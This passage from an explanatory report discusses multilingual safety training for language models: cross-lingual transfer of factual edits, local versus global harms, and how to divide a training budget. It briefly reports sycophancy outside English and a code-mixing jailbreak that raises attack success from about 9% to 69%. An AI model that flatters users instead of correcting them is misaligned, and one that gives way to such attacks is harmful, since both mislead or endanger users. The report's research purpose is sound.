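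In an accompanying experiment with 300 people, ambiguous corrections sometimes left the false belief in place. Indirectness may be normal politeness in Hindi or Yoruba, so copying blunt English corrections into those languages could make the model rude without making it more honest. Native speakers should judge whether a correction is clear. Earlier studies disagree about the direction of the gap. Two found more sycophancy outside English, while another found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi.

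### Do corrections made in English carry over?

Banerjee and colleagues base their warning about "English-only upgrades" partly on factual edits. These edits change a few of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one question, such as who is prime minister.

The original experiments in *Breaking Boundaries* (Banerjee, Halder and colleagues, 2024) used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, to make about 550 edits from each of two datasets, and tested the edits in eight languages. The table shows how often, in percent, the model gave the new answer in each language on one dataset.

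| Language tested | ROME, edited in that language | ROME, edited in English | MEMIT, edited in that language | MEMIT, edited in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 83 | 50 | 73 | 54 |
| French | 83 | 49 | 79 | 51 |
| Hindi | 2 | 56 | 45 | 2 |
| Tamil | 12 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| Kannada | 21 | 1 | 14 | 0 |

English edits reached German and French about half the time but almost never reached Tamil or Kannada. The Hindi results are inconsistent, as English edits worked far better than Hindi ones under ROME and far worse under MEMIT. The European results also come from Mistral-7B, while each Indian language had its own specialised model, so the differences may reflect the models as well as the languages. Some edits failed even in the language where the researchers made them, which is a weakness of the editing method rather than of transfer. The clearest evidence of poor transfer is Tamil under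 MEMIT, where Tamil edits worked 48% of the time and English edits 1%.

In a newer study, *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the same models for every language. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English with a third method, AlphaEdit. The edits succeeded 97% of the time in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. This test is more lenient, because an edit passes if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would write something else. Chinese did no better than Hindi despite having far more text.

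Verma and colleagues also worked out why the edits fade. These methods treat part of the model as a lookup table, in which one internal pattern (the key) retrieves another (the value). A ROME edit adds a change r₁ to the value retrieved by the English key k₁. If the same subject in Hindi has the key k₂, the change that arrives is

α · r₁, where α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

Here C summarises the keys the model normally uses. If the two keys match, α is 1 and the whole edit carries over. In Llama, α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. The Hindi answer also needs a change that points mostly in a different direction from r₁, so matching keys wouldn't be enough. Training the model to bring the keys closer together raised α a great deal, but the edits carried over only somewhat better.

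The warning holds fairly well for single facts, especially in languages distant from English, but not for refusal training in general. In the European experiments, English-only training made responses much safer in all eleven other languages. A developer who learns that the model calls a poison edible should correct the fact in every language where people might ask about it, and test the model in each one.

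Banerjee and colleagues also report that refusal weakens when attackers mix two languages within a sentence, as many Hindi and Arabic speakers do every day. Attack success rose from about 9% in English to 69% with mixed languages. Testing each language separately would not reveal this weakness.

### Harms that depend on the place

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha et al., 2024) distinguishes global harms from local ones. People almost anywhere recognise global harms, such as instructions for a bomb, while recognising local harms takes knowledge of a particular culture or history.

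Neuwinger and colleagues tested how much local terms matter by filling the same sentences with either generic or local harmful terms. The two versions got unsafe answers about equally often, but not always for the same requests. Of every 100 requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one version, roughly 42 got one in both, 32 only with generic terms and 26 only with local terms. (The researchers report the last figure as about 45% of the failures specific to one version.) A developer who tested only generic terms would therefore miss about a quarter of the known failures.

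That quarter may overstate the importance of culture. Changing any term can change the result, and the researchers found that testing only one set of terms per sentence missed about half of the sentences that could get an unsafe answer. Replacing one set of generic terms with another might change the results nearly as much as replacing it with local terms. Comparing the effects of these two replacements would show how much of the difference is local.

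Work in other regions supports the need for local data but doesn't repeat this comparison. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a filter for South-East Asian languages, trained partly on locally sourced prompts, that stopped 48% more attacks than a filter built mainly for English. Adding crudely translated training data made a similar filter in Singapore perform worse. Another project trained a filter on culturally adapted examples in nine languages and found that it also worked in languages it wasn't trained on, so even local data may partly transfer to other languages. All of these filters are separate from the chatbot, whose own behaviour may differ.

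Toxicity scores can miss local harms. The review by Banerjee and colleagues describes tests across 11 cultures in which models with acceptable scores still gave answers that local annotators found insulting or harmful. Training on preferences collected from people in those cultures substantially reduced the problem.

Developers also have to decide which harms the training data should cover. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) adapted an English safety dataset for Hausa by replacing Western organisations with local ones and restoring threats that machine translation had softened. It also dropped copyright, white-collar crime, animal abuse and privacy violations as irrelevant to Hausa speakers. Dropping copyright seems reasonable, but dropping privacy is doubtful, since Hausa speakers also have phones that a jealous partner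 could track. Developers should ask a range of speakers before removing a category, because the model will then have no examples of it to learn from.

### One budget for three behaviours

Suppose a developer has 6,000 examples to divide among refusal, harmlessness and honesty in ten languages. As in the earlier three-language calculation, an example in one language counts as a fraction t of an example in another. The developer wants the equivalent of 500 examples of each behaviour in every language. If each language gets n examples of its own, that requires

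n × (1 + 9t) = 500

The values of t below are invented, and a real t would differ between pairs of languages.

| Behaviour | Assumed t | Examples per language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, including global harms | 0.5 | 91 | 910 |
| Avoiding local harms | 0.05 | 345 | 3,450 |
| Honesty, if it transfers as well as refusal | 0.5 | 91 | 910 |
| Honesty, if it transfers as poorly as local harms | 0.05 | 345 | 3,450 |

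Refusal can rely heavily on transfer, so it takes less than a sixth of the budget. Local harms take more than half, because fluent speakers have to supply most of those examples separately for each language. That leaves 1,640 examples for honesty, or 164 per language. This is enough if t is at least 0.23. If t is 0.05, each language gets the equivalent of 238 examples, less than half the target.

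**The evidence on honesty is too thin to set these shares.** None of the studies above trained a model to admit ignorance in one language and then tested whether it did so in Hausa, Khmer or Yoruba. The confidence results suggest t could be fairly high, but the factual edits suggest it is close to zero for individual facts. The developer should hold the 1,640 examples in reserve and run a pilot before dividing them.

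Using the reserve to teach facts makes little sense, because Hausa alone has far more names for poisons, medicines and foods than 164 examples could cover. Correcting a few of the most dangerous mistakes is worthwhile, but the remaining facts should come from pretraining text or a system that looks them up. Safety examples are better suited to teaching a general habit, such as answering "I don't know what that product is, so don't eat it until someone has checked the label."

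The pilot could start with a few hundred English examples of admitting ignorance, mixed with questions the model can answer so that it doesn't learn to admit ignorance every time. Fluent speakers would then test the model in each language with about 100 questions it could answer before training and 100 about invented things or false premises. They should count correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately, then dispute some of the correct answers to see whether the model changes them. If it admits ignorance in Hausa about as often as in English and still answers the questions it could answer before, the Hausa examples can cover local harms instead.
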